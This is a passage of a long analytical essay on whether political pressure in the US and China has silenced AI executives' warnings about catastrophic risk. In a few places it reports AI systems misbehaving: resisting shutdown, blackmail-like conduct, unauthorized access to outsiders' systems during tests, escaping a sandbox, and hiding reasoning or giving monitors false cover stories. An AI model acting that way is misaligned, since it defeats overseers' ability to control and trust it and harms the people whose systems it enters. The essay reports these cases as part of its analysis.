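- AI models, including Anthropic's own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.
- Four of the company's models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.
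- Models were getting better at evading oversight, and might soon work too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

Anthropic said that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result" of their growing skill at concealment. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The statements about catastrophic risk in Anthropic's prospectus are unusual because politicians can hardly ask the company to remove them, even if, like Senator Moreno, they dislike hearing such statements from a company that wants people to invest their savings.

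The IPO filing is weaker evidence of what Amodei believes. Companies rarely get into trouble for listing too many risks, so lawyers tend to include everything. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing offers little to people who will never own the shares, and called for a second kind of prospectus for the public. Securities law does not require one because it protects buyers of shares.

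The prospectus also shows how political pressure becomes a business risk. Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among its risk factors. It also warned that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay buying or not buy at all. Shareholders can reasonably want the chief executive to have fewer quarrels with the government, because those quarrels may cost them money.

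An investor is also likely to worry about the pace of new products. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said this might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Shareholders with these concerns may not mind a chief executive who talks about extinction as long as the next model comes out on time, but they would object if he slowed down as he recommends.

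### State money and Hong Kong listings

In China it is harder to tell an investor's complaint from an official's. Besides its Hangzhou backers, Zhipu has investors tied to the cities of Zhuhai and Chengdu. The managers of such funds answer to officials. If one of them told a founder that his interviews were too gloomy, the founder would not know whether the manager was worried about returns or passing on a message from the Party. DeepSeek was an exception for a long time, because Liang Wenfeng funded it from his own hedge fund.

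Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes chatbots and video models, listed there a day later. Hong Kong also requires companies to tell investors about material risks, so a founder who publicly predicted a catastrophe would create much the same problem for his company's lawyers as Amodei did for Anthropic's. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments on severe risks, and an investor could reasonably have asked which risks it meant. But both companies had more immediate risks to explain. The US government had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and three Hollywood studios were suing MiniMax for copyright infringement.

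A mainland company that lists in Hong Kong also has to file its plans with China's securities regulator. Under rules from 2023, the banks and law firms that prepare the documents may not distort or disparage China's laws, policies, business environment or courts. That July, Reuters reported that the regulator had asked law firms to tone down descriptions in prospectuses of the risks of doing business in China.

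A company would not obviously break this rule by writing that a model could escape human control, particularly since the government's own safety framework discusses the same danger. It might well break the rule if it wrote that Beijing's drive to spread AI through the economy was moving too fast to be safe. A Chinese company that disclosed such a risk could lose the approval it needs to list, while an American company could face a shareholder lawsuit for leaving it out.

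## Have executives said less because of the pressure?

If political pressure were discouraging executives from talking about catastrophic risk, the clearest sign would be fewer warnings. Executives could also keep warning but in vaguer words, for example by saying "serious risks" where they once said "extinction". They could move their warnings from speeches to technical documents that few voters read, or praise the president whenever they give a warning. If pressure caused any of these changes, the change should have come after the pressure began and should be clearest among the executives with the most to lose.

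The American record allows a rough test, because several of the same people were already speaking in 2023.

### The 2023 baseline

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. Musk did not, but two months earlier he had signed a letter asking labs to pause for six months.

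They had used similar language elsewhere, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some examples. Altman had called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", Musk had called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", and Amodei had put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

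This is an awkward baseline because 2023 was an unusually easy year for executives to talk about catastrophic risk. The Biden White House invited Altman and Amodei to discuss AI risks that same month, and hundreds of well-known people signed the statement alongside them. If executives said less later, they may have been afraid, or the subject may just have become less popular.

### Altman's two Senate hearings

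Altman's testimony is the best evidence that what executives say did change. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licenses.

On 8 May 2025, three months after Vance's speech in Paris, Altman testified at another Senate hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race". This time he said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a powerful model, and asked for light federal regulation.

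Altman had reversed his position on regulation, but he still warned of danger. In July 2025 he told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that he worried about people losing control of an AI system, and about AI taking over by accident as society came to depend on it. He would hardly have said this to that audience if he had been afraid to raise the subject. He may have dropped his support for licensing because the new administration disliked it. But licensing would also have slowed down OpenAI, which by then was much bigger, had data centers to build, and faced a new Chinese rival in DeepSeek.

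Other executives' estimates of the danger did not fall in 2025 either. Musk, then working for Trump, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20%. In September of that year, Amodei gave his figure of 25%, the top of his earlier range.

OpenAI's writing did become calmer. *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) opens by remarking how little daily life changed after computers passed the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. But further down, the company called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and raised the possibility of slowing the whole field.

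In 2026 the tone changed again, and OpenAI said more about risk, whereas a chilling effect would predict that it would say less. In April it published a policy paper on superintelligence. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Fortune (2026) that the paper was "a real improvement" on the company's vaguer earlier documents, and praised its ideas on audits and incident reports. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote a post that The Decoder found much more cautious than the company's statements of October 2025. At that time OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the new post, Altman and Pachocki expected AI to do "a significant fraction" of the research by that date, alongside people, and said that automating everything would be dangerous.

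Both texts came out after the Pentagon penalized Anthropic, so OpenAI's leaders had already seen what could happen to a competitor when they became more outspoken. They also had more to worry about. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's appeal for a slower race three days before Amodei's essay appeared.

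### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

The warnings continued after Trump's "hoax" posts in September. In early November, Altman named loss of control as one of two ways AI could go "really wrong", according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed shared limits on AI development. Altman and Greg Brockman expanded the idea eight days later, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December.

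Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a passage. Its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the word or piece that did come next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better.

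Each lab would promise not to go below an agreed score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but said the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

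Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. The statement is about as strong as anything Altman said in 2023, and Brockman's signature makes it more notable, because he and his wife are among Trump's biggest donors.

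On policy, though, the two men were vaguer than Altman had been in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Instead of the licensing agency, they proposed an agreement among labs, with "society" deciding how far AI should surpass people.

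Political pressure could explain this. Trump had rejected new rules for AI, and an agreement among companies requires less of him than a new agency would. Disagreement between the two authors is another possible explanation, since co-authors who disagree tend to write loosely. Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that he and Brockman both thought it a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI but had different views of the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Altman had also asked the UN Security Council in September for standards that countries would share, so he still wanted governments to play some part.

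The vocabulary has changed too. The 2023 statement was about extinction, while the title of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is about control, a word Xi Jinping also uses. Altman and Brockman called for limits in their first paragraph, but in the same sentence they argued for continuing to build AI, and they then described its benefits for science, medicine and national security. This makes the warning easier for politicians to accept, though it reassures them more than it flatters them. The statement in this record that comes closest to praising officials is still Amodei's from October 2025, which stressed how much he and the administration agreed on.

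Kaplan's reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) is mostly about whether loss is a good basis for limits, although it looks at first like a warning hidden in a technical document. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable by doing more of this training.

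But Kaplan's warning was firm. He wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Six months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said only that full self-improvement "might increase" the risk of people losing control. Between the two statements, Anthropic had faced the export order, Trump's posts and Senator Moreno's letter.

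Kaplan also published figures that labs normally keep secret. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identified three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last well ahead of anything Anthropic had put on sale. A company trying to avoid attention would not have disclosed how strong its secret models were, though few voters will read Kaplan's article.

### What the American record leaves open

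Altman, Amodei and Musk have not said less about catastrophe since the pressure began. OpenAI's statements were softest in 2025, before the government took its harshest measures against any AI company. What changed was mostly what Altman asked Congress to do.

This doesn't prove that the pressure had no effect. The dangers became much more visible in 2026, so executives had more to warn about, and they might have said even more without the pressure. The test also relies on people who were already famous for their warnings. Pressure would probably have more effect on, say, the head of a smaller company with a Pentagon contract who considered speaking for the first time in March 2026 and decided against it, and that decision would leave no record.

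### Studies that count companies' statements

Researchers have counted how often companies write about AI risk, though these counts cover documents rather than executives' speeches. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of companies' annual reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. If political pressure discouraged companies from writing about AI risk in general, it did not prevent this increase. But the figure counts a bank's concern about a biased loan model the same as a lab's concern about extinction.

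*Unmitigated?* (2026) reviewed the public statements of the world's 1,000 largest companies and estimated that 62% acknowledged no AI risk. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. Discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud came up most often, while misalignment rarely did. Most of these companies don't build frontier AI and have never been criticized for doomerism, so they show how common silence on misalignment is without political pressure. The study covers only one period, so it can't show whether companies' statements have changed.

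A count of documents also doesn't show whether the wording became vaguer. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) took 495 individual sentences about AI from the annual filings for 2024 of three groups of American companies, removed headings and empty phrases, and sorted the remaining 444 by hand according to the risk they described. A similar study could score each sentence in executives' speeches from 2023 to 2026 for how severe a harm it names and whether it asks the government to act. Altman's two hearings would probably differ more in his requests for government action than in the severity of the harms he named.

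In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 American and Chinese documents line by line, including companies' white papers. They found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, before most of the pressure on either side, so repeating the study could measure change since then. It would be less useful for detecting fear, because Chinese companies already write white papers knowing that officials will read them.

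### What employees say and their leaders do not

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI talked to Axios in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

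The sources said they were worried because the models had been difficult, or even impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then fail.

The companies' replies were more general. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

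Employees disagree about whether self-censorship explains the difference between what they and executives say about the risks. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said executives were frightened in private and chose sensible-sounding words for the press, which would mean they are saying less than they believe. But several of Mills's sources said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and sources with direct knowledge feared that their leaders would put profits first. If they are right, some leaders may be less worried than their staff.

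The gap between what executives say and what their employees say also predates the pressure. In June 2024, when Biden was still president, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI. They complained that companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*). So money and secrecy were already enough to make executives say less than their employees. Political pressure may have widened the gap since then, but nobody has measured it the same way then and now.

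On one occasion outsiders learned what a leader had told his staff. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, though he thought getting them to agree would be hard. The news came out on 11 September. The next day Altman said publicly that pacing was a primary topic at the company, and OpenAI representatives later told reporters that they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, ABC News reported. His private and public messages were similar. However, chief executives know that remarks to a whole company tend to leak, so a conversation with two or three colleagues would be better evidence.

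### Why the same test fails in China

No head of a large Chinese AI company is known to have talked about extinction as Altman did in 2023, so there are no earlier statements to compare today's with. The best-known Chinese signatories of the extinction statement were academics.

Liang Wenfeng gave two long interviews to a Chinese business outlet in 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek became famous and the travel restrictions began. He talked about research, prices and open source, and said little about danger. That suggests the current restrictions did not silence him. But China's controls on speech are much older, and he could already have been cautious.

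Fear, low concern and commercial caution could each explain Chinese executives' silence, as they could anywhere. Another possible explanation is that Chinese models are still too weak to reveal the risks, as Eric Xu has suggested. Silence favors one of these explanations only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the others. If, to use invented numbers, a frightened founder would avoid the subject 98% of the time and an unworried founder 99% of the time, a founder's silence would multiply the odds that he is frightened rather than unworried by 0.98/0.99, a change of about 1%, and an observer would learn almost nothing even from a year of it.

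Other evidence would be more useful, because the explanations predict different things:

| Reason for quiet | Private remarks | After leaving the company | If officials endorse the warning | If Chinese models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of officials | More worried than public ones | Somewhat bolder | More warnings | Little change |
| Low concern | As calm as public ones | No change | Polite repetition at most | Little change |
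| Weaker models | Calm for now | No change | Little change | More warnings |
| Commercial interest | More worried than public ones | Bolder | Little change | Little change |

The table is simplified, but it shows that leaked remarks alone would not be enough to tell whether political pressure had kept a founder quiet. A founder who was worried in private could be hiding it from the regulator or from his customers, and his reaction to official approval would help show which.

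A little evidence suggests that executives become bolder once they leave their companies. Zhang Hongjiang had left his company and was speaking abroad when he put humanity's survival above national interests. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed the 2023 extinction statement after he had moved to Tsinghua University. But people who care about AI's dangers may also be more likely to move into research, and neither man is known to have held these views while he was running a company.

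Chinese officials may have provided a better test in November, when *Qiushi* printed that AI could threaten human survival. If fear was the main thing keeping founders quiet, some should start to say the same, but only three weeks have passed, which is too soon to tell. What executives say abroad is becoming less useful as evidence, because they now reportedly need permission to travel, and those who plan to return to China have reason to be careful wherever they speak.

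In China, reporters would also struggle to repeat the Axios investigation. A Chinese engineer who described his employer's unreleased models to a foreign journalist could be charged with leaking secrets, so a lack of leaks from Chinese labs doesn't mean their staff are calm.

### Who rewards a warning?

Silence isn't the only thing that can misrepresent what an executive believes, because in both countries some warnings also bring rewards.

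In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. A company that admits the danger can present itself as more careful than its rivals. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI treated Coxon's resignation post as a chance to show off their own safety work, shortly before they hoped to sell shares. What American executives say therefore reflects both the pressure to say less and the rewards for warning. Amodei may keep warning despite strong pressure to stop because his customers, staff and much of the public like him for it.

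Critics sometimes add that talk of extinction attracts investors by making the technology sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. If so, executives gain less money from their warnings than the critics think.

A Chinese founder has less public anxiety to appeal to than an American one. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The founder's reward would come from officials, who like companies to repeat the government's language about safe development and human control. A founder might repeat it because he is worried, or because he wants a model registered. If Chinese executives began to warn about human survival after the *Qiushi* article, that would suggest that official permission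 matters, but it would not show how many of them believe the warning.

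## How do the mechanisms and their severity compare?

No chief executive in either country is known to have gone to prison for warning about AI. Comparing the severity of the pressure therefore means looking at what officials did to business leaders who annoyed them in other ways, and at what else they have the power to do.

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies pressure? | Regulators, Party bodies, security agencies, state investors | The president, his advisers, federal departments, members of Congress, rivals |
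| On what legal basis? | Broad powers over security, data, model registration and travel | Purchasing, export and consumer law; an insult needs no legal basis |
| Before or after the speech? | Mostly before | Mostly after |
| Worst penalty for a business leader who annoyed officials | 18 years in prison, officially for corruption | A government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which a judge blocked |
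| Worst penalty for a catastrophe warning alone | None known | Public insults, no proven penalty |
| How likely is a penalty? | Unknown, because almost nobody has tried | Ridicule is very likely, a formal penalty much less so |
| How predictable is it? | Officials' position on AI is stable, but their punishments are hard to foresee | The law on speech is fairly clear, but the president's reaction is hard to foresee |
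| What remedy exists? | Almost none in court | Lawsuits, with uncertain results |
| Can the speaker leave? | Trips abroad reportedly need approval | Yes |
| Can he find allies? | Few who could support him openly | The opposition party, states, trade groups, the press |

### Permission, favor and allies

American courts almost never let officials stop a statement in advance, so American executives usually speak first and face the consequences later. Chinese executives have to deal with officials earlier, because they need them to register their next models and, reportedly, to approve trips to foreign conferences. A platform may also delete the video of a speech before many people have seen it. This kind of pressure produces few punishments to count, because most people adjust before they are punished.

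The United States has also moved toward government approval of AI products. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, pointed out in June 2026 that OpenAI had to ask the US government for an approved list of customers before releasing a model. A company waiting for approval from either government has a reason to be tactful.

Executives face different uncertainties in the two countries. Chinese officials have said since 2024 that AI is dangerous, that people must control it and that China should develop it quickly. Chinese founders know what they are supposed to say, but not what would happen if they said something else. In the United States, the Constitution protects executives' right to warn about catastrophic risk, but the administration's attitude keeps changing. Two writers on China, Wang and Gewirtz, complained in June that the administration had "careened from extreme to extreme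 on AI policy".

The penalty in Washington also depends on personal relations. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025) described how Trump praises and attacks individual chief executives, who in turn seek his approval. Amodei sought it less than most, and *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) linked the company's troubles to his decision not to seek Trump's approval in this way.

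Business groups supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit with a joint brief (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), and the court's April order lists other supporting briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union and retired senior military officers. Chief executives are warier of speaking under their own names. Modern Diplomacy's *Why Corporate America's Criticism of Trump Remains Measured* (2026) contrasts their caution with the more open criticism during Trump's first term, and cites governance experts who suspect that they fear repercussions. A company can object through a trade group's brief without exposing its chief executive.

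Chinese companies sometimes look for safety abroad instead. Ning Leng, who studies how the Party-state uses private firms, said in a book talk summarized by Georgetown University that political costs are much lower in countries with a stronger rule of law, even if labor costs more. The exit bans on the founders of Manus show that moving a company abroad offers limited protection if its founders still travel to China.

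### One statement in two countries

Suppose a sitting chief executive says at a conference that AI may kill everyone and that his government is moving too fast.

In the United States, Amodei's experience shows much of what would happen to an AI executive who warned of catastrophic risk. The president and his advisers would ridicule the executive within days. A senator might write to him, rivals might ask him to tone down his warnings, and the president's opponents would quote him. No government official could fire him, though his board might.

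The consequences would then depend on his company's other business with the government. If it was negotiating a contract or about to release a powerful model, officials might treat it more harshly. Judge Lin found that this had happened to Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the designation it reviewed to the contract dispute alone. The company could sue and might get relief quickly, as Anthropic did when Lin suspended most of the measures 17 days after it filed its lawsuits. A smaller contractor would probably do worse, because it would have less money for lawyers and might depend on one government customer, but this is an inference, since no such case is public.

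No documented Chinese case matches the whole statement. Predicting that AI may kill everyone would probably cause the founder little trouble, especially if he quoted *Qiushi*. Criticizing Beijing would be much more dangerous. Platforms can delete the clip and have removed gloomy material on other subjects, so he might never reach a large audience. Someone would then probably call him, perhaps a Party official or the manager of a state fund invested in his company. This too is an inference, although scholars have described similar warning interviews.

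Officials could formally summon the founder, as they did Jack Ma nine days after his speech. They could also delay the registration of the founder's next model or refuse his next trip. The registration power is public record, and several news outlets have reported the travel controls, but no one has documented officials using either to punish a warning about AI. An investigation into another subject might follow months later, and outsiders would disagree about the motive, as they do about the fine on Alibaba. Prison is conceivable but unlikely for this offense.

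A Chinese AI founder would have no opposition party to quote him, and his peers might not defend him. One Chinese technology founder would talk to Fortune (2022) only under a pseudonym for an article about Ma and other company heads.

If both executives left out the criticism of their governments, the Chinese executive would be fairly safe, but the American would benefit less because Trump called the prediction itself a hoax.

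### Rare and ruinous, or frequent and moderate

A simple model can show how such different systems might deter people equally. Let *p* be the chance of a penalty, *L* its size, *r* the share of the harm that courts or allies can undo, and *B* the benefit of speaking. A person who weighs costs against benefits stays silent when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *B*

Take two imaginary countries. All the numbers are made up, and *L* and *B* use the same arbitrary units.

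| Type of penalty | *p* | *L* | *r* | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and ruinous | 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Frequent and moderate | 40% | 50 | 50% | 10 |

The deterrent is the same in both countries. Someone who would gain 8 from speaking out stays quiet in either one, while someone who would gain 15 speaks. But if equal numbers of people spoke out, the country with moderate penalties would punish forty times as many of them, so counting punishments would make that country look far more repressive.

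Speakers don't know *p*. In the country where penalties are rare, if *p* could be anything from 0 to 2%, with an average of 1%, a person who goes by averages would still have an expected loss of 10. But many people plan for the worst plausible case when they cannot judge the odds, a habit economists call ambiguity aversion. Someone who assumed 2% would expect to lose 20. In the country with frequent penalties, people have seen many cases and might put *p* between 35% and 45%, so the same caution raises the expected loss only to 11.25. A cautious person who would gain 15 from speaking would therefore speak where penalties are frequent but stay silent where they are rare and ruinous.

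When two mechanisms otherwise seem equally severe, personal danger is also a reason to rank one higher. A founder serves a prison sentence alone and can't get the time back, whereas a company can spread a financial loss among thousands of shareholders and a court can restore a contract. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) cites a 2017 survey in which personal legal threats made people censor themselves more than the existence of a relevant law did.

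Their own model has an authority that chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. A chief executive speaks in public, so the authority is sure to notice. If it punishes every violation equally, their formula then simplifies, and a person who wants to go beyond the limit does so only when

*b* × (*d* − *t*) > *s*

Here *d* is how bluntly he wants to speak, *t* is how much bluntness the authority tolerates, *b* is how much he cares about saying what he thinks, and *s* is the severity of the punishment. If the condition fails, he speaks exactly as bluntly as the authority tolerates. That would look a lot like a founder who talks about "human control" but never mentions the government's pace.

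Daymude and colleagues also prove that an authority can suppress all dissent without punishing anyone if it tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and credibly threatens severe enough punishment. The lack of recorded punishments in China therefore doesn't show that its government is tolerant. In their simulations, an authority starts out moderate and adjusts its policy step by step. Whether it ends up suppressing dissent depends heavily on how willing people are to bear punishment early on. If real governments behave this way, Anthropic's decision to sue and keep publishing may have protected other American companies too. The simulated population is an abstraction, though, and the researchers assume that China is intolerant and severe rather than measuring it.

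The benefit of speaking matters as much as the expected penalty. American labs win some public credit for candor, and Chinese founders probably win less. If the benefit, *B*, were 12 in the United States and 3 in China, an expected penalty of 10 would silence only the Chinese founder, even though both executives faced the same pressure.

Nobody knows the real values. There have been almost no attempts in China to learn from. The American record is longer, and the D.C. Circuit's account of it implies a low *p*. In the ruling reproduced by Reason, Judge Katsas noted that Anthropic had argued for safety limits since its founding. The Pentagon nevertheless included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025, and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay of January 2026. This is decent evidence about one department up to February, but little evidence of how the White House would treat a new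 warning today.

The value of *r* is also unsettled. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear Anthropic's case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### What the published ratings measure

Several organizations rate political freedom in both countries, but they rate whole societies, not the freedom of AI executives in particular. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks experts on each country the same questions, most of them scored from 0 to 4, and combines their answers statistically. In its list of the most common declines, V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts a decline only if the score has fallen at least half a point since the country's democratic decline began and the margins of error do not overlap. The United States had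 fallen on several measures, including legislative oversight of the executive and whether laws are transparent and predictably enforced. These two measures are relevant to a company trying to guess how much a warning will hurt it.

Freedom House (2026), an American group, scores countries on a 100-point scale based on 25 questions. The question about whether people can discuss sensitive topics without fear of retribution is worth only four points. The group lowered the United States' score by three points for 2025, partly because of growing pressure on free expression, but still rated the country Free. China has scored about 9 for years. Freedom House rates internet freedom separately, and Vesteinsson reported in the latest edition of those ratings that China was still among the world's worst environments for it.

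Three ratings of American democracy fell in 2025, but by very different amounts. In figures compiled by the Pew Research Center, the Freedom House score fell from 84 to 81, less than 4%. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index fell from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, less than 3%. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy fell from 0.75 to 0.57, or 24%. The scales differ, so these percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them is still large enough to matter.

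Jaya Wen of Harvard Business School measured how closely Chinese companies' language follows that of the Communist Party. According to *For Companies in China, Political Loyalty Comes at a Cost* (Azpúrua, 2025), the resemblance began to grow in 2015 as companies tried to reduce the risk that the state would take their assets. Applying the same method to American companies' statements about Trump would test convergence better than anecdotes about flattering speeches do.

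### Are the systems converging?

People who see convergence mostly point to the tools officials use. Xu compares Amodei with Ma because both told their governments how to regulate an industry and got a kind of regulation they had not wanted. In Amodei's case, the export order came two days after his essay on AI policy. Wang and Gewirtz make the same comparison, writing that Washington was "skating close to its own Jack Ma moment".

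Judge Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government, in a ruling quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Public examples also teach Chinese founders where the limits are. A philosopher writing in the Miami Herald argues that authoritarian governments often control technology without direct censorship, by discrediting any safeguards that do not suit them. On this view, calling a warning a hoax can have some of the same effect as censoring it.

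Executives in the two countries also seem to behave more alike than they used to. In *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*, Alpert (2026) describes Jensen Huang spending much of a conference speech in Washington praising Trump, and likens this to the deference Chinese technology leaders show to Beijing.

But Ma wanted less regulation and Amodei wanted more, so restrictions on a powerful model were closer to what Amodei had recommended. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* blames Anthropic's warnings for encouraging government control. If that is right, officials listened to the company. Wang and Gewirtz also partly blame the heads of AI labs, whom they accuse of "doom trolling" without a plan for working with the government.

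The damage also differed greatly. The export controls on Anthropic ended after 18 days, while Ma's speech, in Xu's words, put Ant's listing "on ice indefinitely". Xu concedes that things in America "are not that bad yet". Wang and Gewirtz do not expect the United States to suffer as China did when Alibaba's shares lost about two-thirds of their value and venture capital funding collapsed.

How fast the systems are converging depends on which ratings we use. If the United States kept losing three Freedom House points a year, it would take 24 years to reach China's score. On V-Dem's index, three more years like 2025 would bring the United States close to zero. Neither calculation is a forecast, but some of the disagreement about convergence may be about which rating to trust.

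### Is the comparison a false equivalence?

People who object to the comparison can point out that Amodei sued the government, published a sequel to his essay and had lunch with the president. The judges who upheld the Pentagon's designation still wrote that "the First Amendment squarely protects Anthropic's advocacy" on the safe use of AI. It is hard to imagine a Chinese court writing this about a founder who criticized Beijing's AI policy.

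American officials can also lose power. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Raw Story's *‘People are terrified’* (2026) reported that large companies that had courted Trump were preparing for investigations and doubted that he would protect them. Before the election, Basu's *Corporate America's Trump trap* (2026) predicted that Democrats would question AI leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg about urging Trump to relax safety rules. American executives can therefore get into political trouble for opposing safety rules as well as for demanding them. They can also hope to outlast a hostile president, whereas Chinese founders cannot wait for an election to replace Xi, who has led China since 2012.

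A change of power doesn't remove the pressure, because executives then have to avoid offending both parties. Basu notes that Trump still controls federal contracts, tariffs and regulators. A company can also remain restricted while its lawsuit awaits a final ruling, as Anthropic is now.

The objection seems right about severity. A penalty that a company can fight in court while its chief executive keeps talking is much less severe than one that stops him from leaving the country. But this does not excuse the American measures, because being freer than China is a low standard for a country whose constitution protects speech.

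### Which officials are more hostile to this topic?

American officials may nevertheless be more hostile than Chinese officials to talk of catastrophic risk from AI. Trump called the idea of an AI catastrophe a hoax, while Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, and the Party's theory journal has printed that it could threaten human survival. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, said that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Judging by the two leaders' words alone, warnings that people could lose control of AI were more welcome in China than in the United States in September.

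Forlini described both leaders as having rejected the idea of slowing AI development. Gao Wen, the state adviser who put development first, wanted rules that make AI trustworthy without holding it back, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Chinese officials accept catastrophic risk as a subject for the state, but it is untested whether they would tolerate a company head who used it to criticize them.

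American officials do not all share Trump's view either. The CIA director, for example, compared AI models to nuclear weapons. By November, when Trump was talking about "joint guardrails" with Xi, the two leaders sounded closer together than in September.
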